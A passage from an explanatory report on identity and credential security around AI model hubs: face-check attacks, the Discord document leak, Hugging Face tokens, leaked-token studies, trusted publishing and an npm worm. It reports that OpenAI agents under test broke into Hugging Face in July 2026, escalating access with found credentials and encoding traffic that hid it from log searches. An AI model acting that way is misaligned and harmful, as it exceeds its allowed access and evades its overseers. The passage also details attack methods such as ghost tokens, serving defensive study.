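An attacker can get past a face check in two ways. In a presentation attack, he holds something up to the camera, such as a printed photograph, another screen or a mask. In an injection attack, he bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video into the software. The video may be a recording of the victim or a deepfake, a video generated by AI.

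Liveness tests were designed mainly for presentation attacks, where a camera may pick up the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen. An injected video need not contain such signs. The DHS liveness track tested products against presentation attacks, so its results are weak evidence of how the same products would handle injection.

The defence against injection is to establish where the video came from. NIST's login guidelines advise the organisation to check the sensor and its device, for example by accepting only a known type of camera or by examining a signed statement from the device about its own hardware. This check does not depend on how convincing the deepfake is, so it should stay useful for longer than a search for visual flaws. Grother reproduces a DHS checklist for spotting fakes by eye, but the signs it lists, such as unnatural blinking, double chins and a blurred face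 behind a hand, will disappear as deepfakes improve.

NIST first included injection detection in its guidelines in the 2025 revision. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has since added it to its criteria. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, says it passed a laboratory test against injected and forged media in September 2025 at the level that the European specification calls high. This is useful evidence about one product, though it comes from the seller. It doesn't show how the rest of the market performs on injection detection, whereas the DHS rally did show this for the other steps.

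Two people can also cheat identity checks by blending their portraits into one image that resembles both. The one with a clean record then uses it to apply for a passport. The passport is genuine, so it passes document validation, and either person's face may match the photograph. Grother traces the problem to countries that let applicants supply their own photographs. Software can look for signs of blending in the portrait alone, but it performs poorly on unfamiliar blending methods. It does better when it can also compare the portrait with a live picture, which a remote check already collects.

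### The theft of Discord users' documents

Every remote document check creates copies of documents that someone has to protect. Discord, a chat platform, requires some users to prove their age. Users who disputed the result could appeal by sending a picture of a government identity document, which an outside customer service company reviewed.

On September 20, 2025, an attacker gained access to Discord's customer support system. According to ThaiCERT's *Discord Discloses Data Breach After Hackers Stole Information from Customer Support System* (2025), the system contained names, usernames, email and IP addresses, messages to the support team with their attachments, and pictures of identity cards, driving licences and passports. It also contained purchase histories and the last four digits of some payment cards. Discord cut off the supplier's access and began an investigation.

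Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that about 70,000 users may have had pictures of their identity documents exposed. The company stressed that the attackers had breached its supplier, 5CA, and not Discord itself. BeyondMachines (2025) reports the attackers' claim that they took 2.1 million identity documents and data on 5.5 million users through a support agent's account. Discord disputed these figures and said the attackers had inflated them to extort money.

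On October 14, 5CA also denied responsibility, saying that nobody had compromised its systems. The attackers' account and 5CA's could both be true, since someone with an agent's valid password can log in without breaking into the employer's systems. Public evidence does not establish how the attackers got in. Either way, users would have found it hard to learn, before sending Discord a passport, who would be able to open the file.

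The Discord leak can give a thief both a clear picture of someone's passport and that person's email address. The thief can then submit the picture as proof of identity to any company that accepts pictures of documents. If the victim maintains a package, the thief could use the picture to support an account recovery request. The victim can pay for a new passport with a new number but can't replace the face in the picture.

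Discord later tried another supplier, Persona. Fortune (2026) reports that the test involved a small number of users and that Discord allowed their information to be stored for up to seven days before deletion. Deleting documents sooner reduces the number a thief can copy at one time. If documents arrive at a steady rate, a seven-day store holds about 2% as many as a store that keeps them for a year. However, an intruder who stays undetected for months can still copy each document as it arrives.

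### The law on biometric data

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless a listed exception applies. The most familiar exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so a company that wants fingerprint readers on its doors in Europe has to offer staff another way in or find a different exception. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though most are far smaller. Biometric Update reports that Spain's regulator fined Yoti, an identity verification company, €950,000 over its handling of biometric data.

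The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the iris, retina, hand geometry or face geometry. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It may not sell the data. It must publish a schedule for destroying the data, and must destroy them once the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

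The Illinois act is powerful because it lets individuals sue. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the state's supreme court held in 2019 that a person can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023 the same court ruled that each scan could count as a separate violation, which exposed employers to very large claims if their workers clocked in by fingerprint every day. The legislature amended the act in 2024 so that a person can receive only one award for repeated scans by the same method.

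The biometric rules in both laws leave out the kind of document picture exposed in the Discord breach. The Illinois act excludes photographs from its definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with technology that can identify the person, which a support agent who looks at a passport does not do. The GDPR's general duties still apply, including keeping the picture secure and storing it no longer than necessary. But the strictest rules cover biometric templates and not document pictures, even though a thief may well find the pictures easier to use.

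### Holding less data

Matching on the user's own device avoids most of these problems, because the organisation holds no biometric data to leak. It also reduces legal exposure. In Barnett v. Apple (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess or collect the fingerprints and faces that customers stored on their own devices. But on-device matching can't establish identity. A phone confirms only that the person holding it matches someone enrolled on it, and its owner may have enrolled under any name or added a relative's finger.

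Where a company does need a central store, it can protect the templates. Ordinary password protection does not work here. A website can store a scrambled version of a password because the user types exactly the same password each time, whereas two scans of a finger always differ slightly, and the scrambled versions would look nothing alike. Template protection uses a transformation that preserves similarity instead. In a simple version, the company multiplies the template x by a secret rotation matrix R and stores only Rx. At the next visit it transforms the new scan, y, in the same way. Rotation leaves distances unchanged:

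‖Rx − Ry‖ = ‖x − y‖.

The system can therefore compare the two without storing x. If a thief copies the database, the company picks a new matrix R, and the stolen versions no longer match anything. However, a thief who also gets the old R can reverse the rotation, so the company has to store R separately from the database. More complex schemes try to remove this weakness, but they are usually slower or less accurate.

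NIST accepts that template protection methods make it possible to revoke a biometric template much like a password, but notes that few are available. Customers would want to see a supplier's method and an outside test of it before relying on the supplier's claims. Dispel, for example, says that it encodes biometric data in a format that nobody can reverse or reconstruct. Template protection secures the database but doesn't help against an attacker who photographs the victim. It therefore matters most for traits that are difficult to collect in other ways, such as the iris scans that some projects use as proof of personhood.

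The simplest measure is to delete data promptly, which works for both document pictures and templates. NIST requires systems to erase the samples they collect at login after use. After an identity check, a company can usually delete the pictures and keep a short record of the result, such as the date, the type of document and whether the person passed. It then can't re-examine a doubtful case later. A company with an appeals process like Discord's needs to keep the picture until somebody has decided the appeal, but seldom for longer.

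For most repositories, the safest course is to reserve document checks for the few cases where a legal name changes the decision. A company hiring an engineer to work on unreleased weights can do better than a selfie by meeting her in person, looking at the original document and enrolling her key on the spot. Her colleagues are also well placed to vouch for her if she later loses the key. Grother finds that software now far outperforms people at comparing unfamiliar faces, but that people may still do better with faces they know well.

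## Access tokens and permission roles on model hubs

Programs authenticate to a model hub with an access token, because a training script running overnight has no one present to touch a security key or look into a camera. The account's owner creates this string while logged in and gives it to the program, which sends it with its requests. Anyone else who obtains the string can send it too, and the hub has no simple way to distinguish their requests from the program's. Hugging Face's tokens begin with hf_, which makes them easy for both the company's scanners and thieves to find in a large body of text.

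### One request to Hugging Face

An engineer's script that needs the weights of her company's private model uses two tokens, one after the other, according to *Authentication and Authorization*, part of the specification for Hugging Face's storage system.

1. The script names the repository and the version it wants, and sends the engineer's token with the request.
2. Hugging Face looks up the token to find out whose it is. If the token is invalid or missing, the request fails with error 401.
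3. Hugging Face checks whether the token, the engineer's account and the company's rules all permit the download. If any of them does not, the request fails, usually with error 403.
4. If they all do, Hugging Face issues a second token for Xet, the system that stores the large files. With it come the address of a storage server and an expiry time.
5. The script sends the second token to the storage server and downloads the weights. If the download outlasts the token, the script uses the engineer's token to get another.

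An upload follows the same steps but needs write permission throughout.

The storage token works for only one repository and one branch, tag or commit. A thief who finds it in a server's logs can use it only on that version of that model, and only until it expires. These limits don't protect against a thief who has the engineer's own token, because he can use it to request new storage tokens.

The request succeeds only if every layer allows it:

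allowed = token scope ∧ account role ∧ repository setting ∧ organisation policy,

where ∧ means "and". The scope is what the engineer permitted this particular token to do. The role is what the company lets her account do. The repository setting makes a model public, private or gated (open only to approved users), and the policy determines which types of token the company accepts. The table applies the rule to two private models, A and B, that belong to the same company.

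| Request | Token | Member's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to A | Read | Admin | Refused, because the token can't write |
| Upload to A | Write | Read | Refused, because the member can't write |
| Download B | Fine-grained, for A only | Write | Refused, because the token doesn't cover B |
| Download A | Write, where the company accepts only fine-grained tokens | Write | Refused, because of the company's policy |
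| Upload to A | Fine-grained, with write access to A | Write | Allowed |

A token never gives a program more permissions than the token's owner has. So when a company removes someone from its organisation on the hub, that person's tokens lose access to the company's private models, even if nobody remembers which machines the tokens are on.

### Read, write and fine-grained tokens

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types of token. A read token gives access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones in the owner's organisations. A write token also allows changes to every repository the owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources the owner selects, such as one model. Hugging Face recommends using a separate token for each purpose, so that the owner can revoke one without affecting the others, and using only fine-grained tokens in production.

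The broad read and write tokens are left over from an older design. In 2024, after someone gained unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored with their hosted applications, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* announced a plan to abolish both types "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything they did. Hugging Face still offered both in August 2026. People probably still use them because they are convenient, since a fine-grained token requires its owner to know in advance what a program will need, while a write token also covers whatever she later decides to do.

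Hugging Face abolished a fourth type of token, which belonged to an organisation rather than a person. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) had shown that the company's servers still accepted these tokens for downloads, though not for uploads, after it had declared them obsolete and changed its Python library to reject them at login. Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso, edited the login function on his own machine and used an exposed token to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed the problem after his report.

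### Roles, groups and token policies

Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four roles for an organisation's members.

| Role | What the member can do with the organisation's repositories |
|---|---|
| Read | Read them |
| Contributor | Also create repositories, and change only those she created |
| Write | Change all of them |
| Admin | Also manage the organisation's members and settings |

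A company can divide its repositories further into resource groups. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes a scheme in which members can access a group's repositories only after an administrator adds them to the group, and can have a different role in each group. For example, a member might have the write role for speech models and the read role for image models, but be unable to see the unreleased language models. Single sign-on, which lets staff log in through their employer's system, can assign the roles automatically from the employer's records.

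Administrators can also restrict the tokens that members use. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* lists three policies: accept all tokens, accept only fine-grained ones, or require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token. A token pending approval can't be used to access the organisation's files. An administrator can later approve a denied token, but revocation is permanent, and the member has to create a replacement. Denying or revoking a token doesn't affect its access outside the organisation, so somebody also has to cancel a leaked token for the whole of Hugging Face.

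Administrators can create fine-grained tokens without approval. This is convenient in a small company, where the administrator would otherwise be approving her own request, but it exempts the accounts whose tokens would do the most harm if stolen. A company that wants a second person to review those tokens has to do so outside Hugging Face's approval system.

GitHub has similar tokens. Its classic tokens can access every repository their owner can, while its fine-grained tokens are limited to selected repositories. Organisations can require approval for fine-grained tokens or block either type. The main difference is that GitHub lets an organisation assign each person a separate role on each repository, even on the free plan, while Hugging Face assigns roles across the whole organisation or, for paying customers, by group.

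### The 2023 criticism of the write role

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) concluded in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* that the hub's organisations violated least privilege, because any member with write permission could modify every model the organisation owned. An attacker who took over one such account could plant malicious code in a famous model that the account's owner had never worked on.

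Resource groups address this criticism for organisations that pay for them. According to Hugging Face's *Resource groups*, the feature is available only on the Team and Enterprise plans. In May 2026, these cost $20 and at least $50 per user per month, respectively, so a ten-person laboratory would pay at least $200 a month. An organisation needs the Enterprise plan to revoke a member's token.

For free organisations, most of the criticism still holds. Hugging Face's guide to the paid plans says that in free organisations "everyone has access to everything". The contributor role, which does not appear among the paid features, limits access a little. It suits someone who works alone on her own models. But if two people maintain a model together, the one who didn't create the repository needs the write role, which also lets her change all the organisation's other repositories.

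Fine-grained tokens are free, but they limit only the programs that use them. A member keeps her full role whenever she logs in, so an attacker who phishes her password and authentication code, as in the npm case, can change every model she can. Only narrower roles prevent this. There are no published figures on how many organisations use resource groups or the contributor role, so it is unclear how much either has reduced the risk.

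### A notebook that needs one gated model

Suppose a data scientist wants to test a gated model in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results and that people often share. She could give the notebook as little access as possible as follows.

1. She asks for access to the model from her own account, and the publisher approves.
2. She creates a fine-grained token that can only read that model and names it after the notebook.
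3. She stores the token in the notebook service's settings, outside the document, and the code fetches it from there.
4. The library sends the token to Hugging Face, receives a storage token for the model and downloads the weights.
5. When the project ends, she deletes the token. Her other programs have their own tokens and carry on working.

Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. If she pastes the token into the code, everyone who receives the notebook also gets the token. Hugging Face warns users not to leak their tokens, but the example on the same documentation page assigns the token directly in the code, and a beginner will probably do the same.

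An access token in a web page's code is exposed to every visitor, because their browsers download the code. Hugging Face's *Accessing Private/Gated Models* says that the company's JavaScript library therefore supports gated and private models only on a server, where visitors can't see the token. The guide recommends a read-only token, but a fine-grained token is safer, because a thief could also use a read-only token to open its owner's private models.

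| | Thief has a write token from a member with the write role | Thief has a token that can only read the gated model |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Every private model and dataset that she can read, in all her organisations | The gated model |
| Upload | New models under her name or her organisation's | Nothing |
| Change | Every repository she can change | Nothing |
| Harm that remains after she deletes the token | Stolen copies, and altered files on users' machines | One copy of a model that the thief could perhaps have obtained by applying for access |

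An attacker can do a lot of damage with a narrowly scoped token if the model it covers is widely used. A token that can write to one model with millions of downloads is more useful to an attacker than a student's token that can write to ten models nobody uses.

### How many tokens leak

The security company GitGuardian counted 23.8 million leaked passwords, tokens and other secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The paper notes that a detected secret may no longer have worked. Studies that check tokens with their issuers provide better evidence of whether they still work.

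In November 2023, Lanyado searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens. GitHub's code search showed only the first 100 of some 2,400 results, so he searched for each possible pair of letters after the tokens' standard prefix and combined the results. He then sent every token to a Hugging Face service that reports its owner and permissions.

He found 1,681 valid tokens that gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of these, 655 had write permission, 77 of them for an organisation's repositories. He confirmed the access by creating an empty model called "test" under Meta's Llama account. Other tokens gave full access to EleutherAI and the BigScience Workshop, research groups whose models had millions of downloads. An attacker with the same tokens could have replaced those models without phishing anyone.

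Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports a much larger search from 2026. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, copied the public datasets on Hugging Face, about 815,000 repositories, and scanned about 670,000 of them without errors. It found 221,303 working credentials, including 787 Hugging Face tokens and 349 GitHub tokens. Of the Hugging Face tokens, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights in an organisation. Of the GitHub tokens, 223 had full write access to their owners' repositories.

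| Study | Places searched | Working Hugging Face tokens | Able to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado, 2023 | Code on GitHub and Hugging Face | 1,681 | 655 (39%) |
| Ayrey, 2026 | Public datasets on Hugging Face | 787 | 237 (30%) |

The two studies searched different places, so the lower count in 2026 does not mean that developers have become more careful. Both companies sell security products and benefit from alarming numbers, but they checked that the tokens worked, which makes their counts harder to exaggerate than counts of strings that only look like tokens.

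Most of the Hugging Face tokens in Ayrey's study had leaked somewhere else first. About 700 came from text that dataset publishers had collected from other people's code and web pages. Another 63 belonged to the publishers themselves, including a write token that the head of product at one AI company had left in the company's own dataset. Once a token is in a dataset, deleting the original does little good, because other people copy the dataset and build new ones from it. One key for another service, pasted into a ChatGPT conversation, had spread to 1,131 datasets.

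The *Exposure Report* by Wiz, another security company, covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. In 2025, Wiz researchers searched the full history of these companies' code on GitHub, including deleted copies and the personal repositories of their staff. Of the companies on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that the researchers could verify. A Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of one company's repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz does not say how many Hugging Face tokens it found in total, so its results are not in the table.

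A token can also leak without anyone publishing it. Aikido found in 2026 that Hugging Face's standard Python client saved tokens in files that other users of the same computer could often read. This matters on the shared servers where many research groups train models. Version 1.16.0 of the client fixed the flaw.

### How quickly leaked tokens stop working

None of these studies measured the usual time between a leak and the token's cancellation. Lanyado says many users and organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens on the day he told them about the leaks, but he doesn't say how many. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the affected company or received no reply.

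Lanyado urged Hugging Face to search for leaked tokens itself, as GitHub already did for its own. Hugging Face now scans everything users upload to public repositories and emails the person responsible when it finds a working secret. If the secret is a Hugging Face token belonging to an Enterprise organisation, it also cancels the token immediately. Other users get only the email, and Ayrey attributes many of the surviving credentials to owners who received one and did nothing. Limiting automatic cancellation to Enterprise organisations is hard to justify, because leaving a public token active does little for its owner and may greatly help a thief. Free accounts need automatic cancellation at least as much as Enterprise ones, which often have security staff to act on an email.

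Anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token can now get it cancelled by sending it to a public address, either alone or in a batch. Hugging Face cancels every genuine token and emails its owner. The reply is the same whether or not a token is genuine, so thieves can't use the service to check stolen tokens. Someone could maliciously cancel a token to break a program that relies on it, but holding the token would already let them do more harm. Researchers who find hundreds of working tokens no longer need to wait for each owner to act.

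### Applications hosted on a hub

Model hubs also run applications, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, such as a web page where visitors can try an image model. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied how the hubs Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope protect such applications, and scanned 972,546 of them.

A private Space runs on a different web domain from the main Hugging Face site, so the browser doesn't send it the visitor's login cookie. Hugging Face therefore adds a temporary token to the Space's web address so that the Space can recognise permitted visitors. The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement with an expiry time. A server can verify the signature quickly because it doesn't need to check a central record. Without that check, though, a token keeps working until it expires, even if the information it was based on has changed.

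Gu and colleagues used this weakness in what they call a ghost token attack. The attacker guesses the names of an organisation that has not yet joined Hugging Face and a Space it will create. He registers both, makes the Space private, obtains a token and deletes both. If the real organisation registers the same names while the token is valid, the attacker can use it to access the private Space. The token lasts 24 hours, so he has to repeat this every day until the organisation registers.

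The researchers tested whether attackers could guess the names from GitHub. Of 8,462 organisations with Spaces on Hugging Face, 51% had the same name as an organisation on GitHub. In those organisations, about 5% of Spaces had the exact name of one of the organisation's GitHub repositories. The attack is therefore possible but requires patience and a good guess, and the study reports no case of its use on a real organisation.

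The exposed log files look more serious because an attacker doesn't have to guess anything. Hugging Face shows the log button only to a Space's developer, but the researchers found that any user could obtain a token that opened the logs of any public Space. Automated analysis flagged 936 Spaces whose code appeared to write secrets to the log, and a manual check of 500 confirmed 94. If the rest are similar, the total is about 176. Hugging Face removed its own hf_ tokens from the logs but left other companies' keys visible. By comparison, GitHub's build service hides every secret that the developer has registered with it.

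The logs sometimes also contained JWTs, since common web server software records the full address of each request. Such leaks are most dangerous for a Space in Dev Mode, which lets the developer edit the running program through a browser. Of 1,807 public Spaces in this mode, 15 had leaked their tokens. An attacker could have used these tokens to change the code and steal data from later visitors.

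The researchers found 65 applications on Hugging Face and Replicate with insecure logins that the developers had built themselves. Each checked the visitor's password against one written in its code, which anyone could download and read. One, from Wichita State University, helped students choose a major and used the password to protect a page of their submissions.

Visitors can also be wrong about whose application they are using. Hugging Face forms a Space's web address by replacing the slash in its name with a hyphen, so alice/face-swap and alice-face/swap would both become alice-face-swap. If Alice deletes her Space, an attacker can register alice-face/swap and take over the address. Any website that still embeds Alice's Space will then show the attacker's. The researchers found 152 websites that embedded Spaces, and nine of them were open to the attack. They recommend that hubs restrict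 the reuse of well-known names, as GitHub does.

Hugging Face paid the researchers $2,369 in rewards and fixed several of the flaws. It had not yet fixed the exposure of the logs when they wrote the paper, and they left that flaw out of their warnings to individual developers. Until Hugging Face confirms a fix, the developer of a public Space should assume that strangers can read anything the Space writes to its log.

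## Credentials for services and automated publishing

Most requests to a repository come from programs. Each time a developer saves a change, a build service may download the code, install a hundred packages and fetch a model for the tests. Servers download their models again when they restart. Companies also have far more machine identities, such as service accounts and keys, than staff. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million machine identities that found 144 for every human identity.

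A build service such as GitHub Actions runs a workflow, a list of commands in a file stored with the code, on a temporary machine. A workflow that publishes a package or a model needs the registry's permission. For years, maintainers usually created an access token and pasted it into the build service's settings, and the service passed it to each run. Any program in that run may be able to copy the token, including the packages that the workflow installs. Strangers wrote most of these packages, and an npm package can run its own script during installation. The copied token keeps working after the run ends, and its owner may never learn of the theft.

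### Trusted publishing, step by step

In 2023, PyPI introduced trusted publishing, which lets maintainers publish packages without storing a token. The maintainer tells the registry in advance which workflow may publish. Each run then proves that it belongs to that workflow by presenting a workload identity, a short-lived signed statement of which program or build job is making the request. This uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another.

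Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* gives the example of a company, Acme, that keeps its training code on GitHub and publishes the resulting model on Hugging Face.

1. A member with the write role opens the model's settings on Hugging Face and registers a trusted publisher: GitHub Actions as the provider, acme/awesome-model-training as the repository, main as the branch and publish.yml as the workflow.
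2. Later, someone merges a change into the main branch, and GitHub starts the workflow.
3. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub fills in the repository, branch, workflow, intended recipient and expiry time, and signs the result.
4. The job sends this statement to Hugging Face and names the model it wants to change.
5. Hugging Face checks the signature with GitHub's public key and compares the details with those the member registered.
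6. If everything matches, Hugging Face returns an upload token that works for that model only and expires after 60 minutes.
7. The job uploads the new weights. The model's history attributes the change to a system user, with a reference to the workflow, and not to a person.

The check in step 5 is

accept = valid signature ∧ right recipient ∧ not expired ∧ every registered detail matches.

Hugging Face checks the statement's intended recipient because a job may send statements to several sites. Without this check, a site that received one could pass it on to Hugging Face and obtain an upload token for itself.

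| Job that asks to change Acme's model | Result |
|---|---|
| publish.yml on the main branch | Accepted |
| publish.yml on an experimental branch | Refused, because the branch differs |
| A test workflow on the main branch | Refused, because the workflow differs |
| publish.yml in a stranger's copy of the repository | Refused, because the repository differs |
| publish.yml on the main branch, after an intruder has rewritten the file | Accepted |

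Hugging Face accepts the last job because the registered details identify the workflow by its location and name, not by the commands in it.

The exchange on PyPI is almost the same, except that the upload token covers all the projects that trust the workflow, while Hugging Face's covers a single repository (Trail of Bits, *Trusted publishing*, 2023).

### Registries and hubs that support it

Trusted publishing spread among package registries before it reached model hubs. PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023) announced the first version, and Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, later wrote a general specification for other registries. GitHub then added it to npm, the JavaScript registry (*npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025), and Hugging Face added it for models (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026).

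| Site | Available since | Upload token |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | April 2023 | Lasts 15 minutes |
| crates.io, the registry for the Rust language | July 2025 | Lasts minutes, and stops working when the workflow ends |
| npm | July 2025 | Short-lived and specific to the workflow |
| Hugging Face | June 2026 | Lasts 60 minutes |

RubyGems and NuGet also support trusted publishing, as does Private Packagist, which hosts companies' internal PHP packages. Figures on its use are scarce. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security work, counted just over 770 packages on crates.io with it set up after the full launch.

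The sites differ in which build services they trust. npm accepts jobs from GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI, but only if they run on those companies' own machines. A similar rule on a model hub would exclude many training jobs, because developers often train on their own clusters. Hugging Face accepts any provider that follows the OIDC standard, including a company's own, so a training cluster can upload its results without a stored token.

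A build job can also use a workload identity to download gated models from Hugging Face. The user registers the workflow on her account, and the job receives a token that can read the gated models she can access. The token can't write anything and, unlike a general read token, can't open her private repositories.

On npm, trusted publishing covers publishing but not installing private packages, so a build workflow that depends on them still needs a stored token. npm recommends making this token read-only to limit the damage if it leaks.

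### How much a short lifetime helps

Suppose a thief copies a token at a random moment during its life. If the token lives for a time L, the average time left is

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2.

At a random moment before it expires, a 90-day token has an average of 45 days left, while a 15-minute token has 7.5 minutes, which is 8,640 times shorter. Hugging Face's 60-minute token has an average of 30 minutes left. The company's personal access tokens work until someone revokes them, so they have no fixed time limit.

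The thief is also less likely to find a short-lived token. If a project publishes once a week, its 15-minute token exists for about 0.15% of the time. A stored token is always there and can turn up years later in a backup or log.

But malware in the build job can take the token as soon as the registry issues it and use it immediately. According to *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), from the security company Secure.com, attackers who took over one npm account in May 2026 published 637 malicious versions of 317 packages in 22 minutes. At that rate, about 29 a minute, they could have published more than 200 in 7.5 minutes. They would have done far less damage with a token for only one of the 317 packages, however long the token lasted.

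### Intruders inside the build job

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that someone who intercepts an identity token can exchange it for upload tokens until it expires. This is more careful and more convincing than GitHub's claim, in its announcement of trusted publishing for npm, that the credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". An intruder who controls the job can request a new identity token from the build service whenever the last one expires, so a 15-minute expiry gives little protection against him. In a GitHub discussion about renewing PyPI's tokens during long uploads, one participant agreed that a job could in principle keep requesting new tokens until it reached its time limit, which he remembered as four or six hours.

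An intruder who can edit the workflow file has even more time, because he can start new jobs. PyPI notes that anyone who can commit to a repository without review can, by default, change its publishing workflow. It therefore advises maintainers to treat a trusted publisher like a token, and to let only people they would give a token to run the workflow.

PyPI also recommends splitting the workflow into two jobs. The first installs the dependencies and builds the package, without permission to request an identity token. The second has that permission and only uploads the finished files. A malicious dependency in the first job can still corrupt the files it helps to build, but it can't publish anything by itself. npm's example workflow instead installs dependencies, builds, tests and publishes in a single job, so a malicious dependency runs with permission to request that token. Developers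 tend to copy examples from documentation, so npm would do well to change this one.

A project can also require a person's approval. With npm's staged publishing, the job uploads a new version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. npm does not accept a workload identity for the approval, because the approval is meant to prove that a person is present. Staging is the default for trusted publishers created since September 3, 2026, but direct publishing is still an option. Staging is a stronger defence than a shorter-lived token, because an intruder who fully controls the build job still can't release what he uploads. However, each release has to wait for a maintainer, who also has to inspect it, since approving every version out of habit would let a malicious one through.

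Reused account names are another problem, as they were with abandoned Spaces. If a GitLab user deletes an account and someone else registers the same name, PyPI will accept the newcomer's jobs as the old user's. Posit's *Trusted publishing* explains that GitHub repositories created since July 15, 2026 have permanent numbers in their workload identities, which a newcomer can't reproduce. Older repositories have to opt in. npm ties each new publisher to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful upload, which must happen within two days.

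Administrators may forget publishers that a former colleague set up. PyPI attaches publishers to the project, not to the person who registered them, so they keep working after that person is removed. A hostile maintainer could register a workflow in her own repository as a publisher and continue publishing after she is removed from the project.

Every trusted publisher depends on the provider's signing key. Anyone who holds that key can create a valid statement for any workflow, with any expiry date, so short lifetimes don't protect against a stolen key. GitHub's key would be very difficult to steal, but companies also run smaller identity systems for their own servers, and in July 2026 an intruder obtained a signing key from one at Hugging Face.

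### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on July 27, 2026. OpenAI agents under test carried out the intrusion from July 9 to July 13, and Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions.

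The intrusion began in a program that processes the datasets users upload. The intruder could read the secrets and tokens this program held for its own work. It then moved through the company's systems, mostly with credentials it found along the way. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises these credentials.

| Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| A server's cloud credentials | New tokens for service accounts in the company's server cluster |
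| A key for signing identity tokens | Valid tokens that the intruder created for itself |
| A system credential shared by several clusters | Administrator rights on all of those clusters |
| A key to the company's private network | A network of 181 devices |
| A GitHub app's credentials | Permission to change source code and propose changes |

The security company Delinea reviewed the same timeline and found 12 steps by which the intruder gained wider access. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, the intruder read a credential in ten of them and made a token with something it had already read in the other two. Delinea sells products that manage such credentials and so has an interest in this interpretation, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also concludes that the intrusion depended mainly on exposed service credentials.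 It recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts.

Short lifetimes would have helped with only some of these credentials. A network key that expires within the hour is useless to an intruder who finds it the next day. But anyone holding the signing key could replace each token that expired, so the key needed to be stored where ordinary programs on the cluster could not read it. The shared credential seems to have caused the most damage. The main problem was that someone had mistakenly given its account administrator rights, and nobody had noticed.

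The intruder read far less than it could have reached. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested that they held solutions to tests of hacking skill. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's summary, which adds that the only customer records the intruder read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. The intruder also read an internal database belonging to that server but did not write to it. According to noze, network records rule out a bulk copy.

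Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of software) matched their expected fingerprints. The intruder had used its access to the source code to propose a change, but the company's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of a malicious package does not mean the intruder lacked write access. The same access would have given an attacker a good starting point for reaching users of Hugging Face's libraries. Those users escaped harm partly because this intruder was looking for test solutions.

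Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and, according to noze, blocked programs there from reading their server's cloud credentials. Several monitoring systems had detected parts of the attack, much of which took place over a weekend, but nobody had connected the signals in time. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

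A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the intruder had encoded much of its traffic. Hugging Face found the rest after it worked out the encoding. Since a log search can miss stolen credentials, the company was right to replace other secrets as a precaution and to advise all its users to replace their access tokens, although it had found no evidence that the intruder had taken users' tokens.

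### The npm worm

The Shai-Hulud worm, which led GitHub to tighten npm's rules in September 2025, used credentials to spread from one developer to the next, whereas the intruder at Hugging Face used them to move between one company's systems. Researchers took the worm's name from the repositories it created.

The worm spread in a cycle, as CNCF TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* and Krebs on Security (2025) describe:

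1. A developer or a build job installs an infected package, and the package's installation script starts the worm.
2. The worm searches the machine for credentials.
3. It publishes what it finds in a new public repository on GitHub, where other thieves can also collect it.
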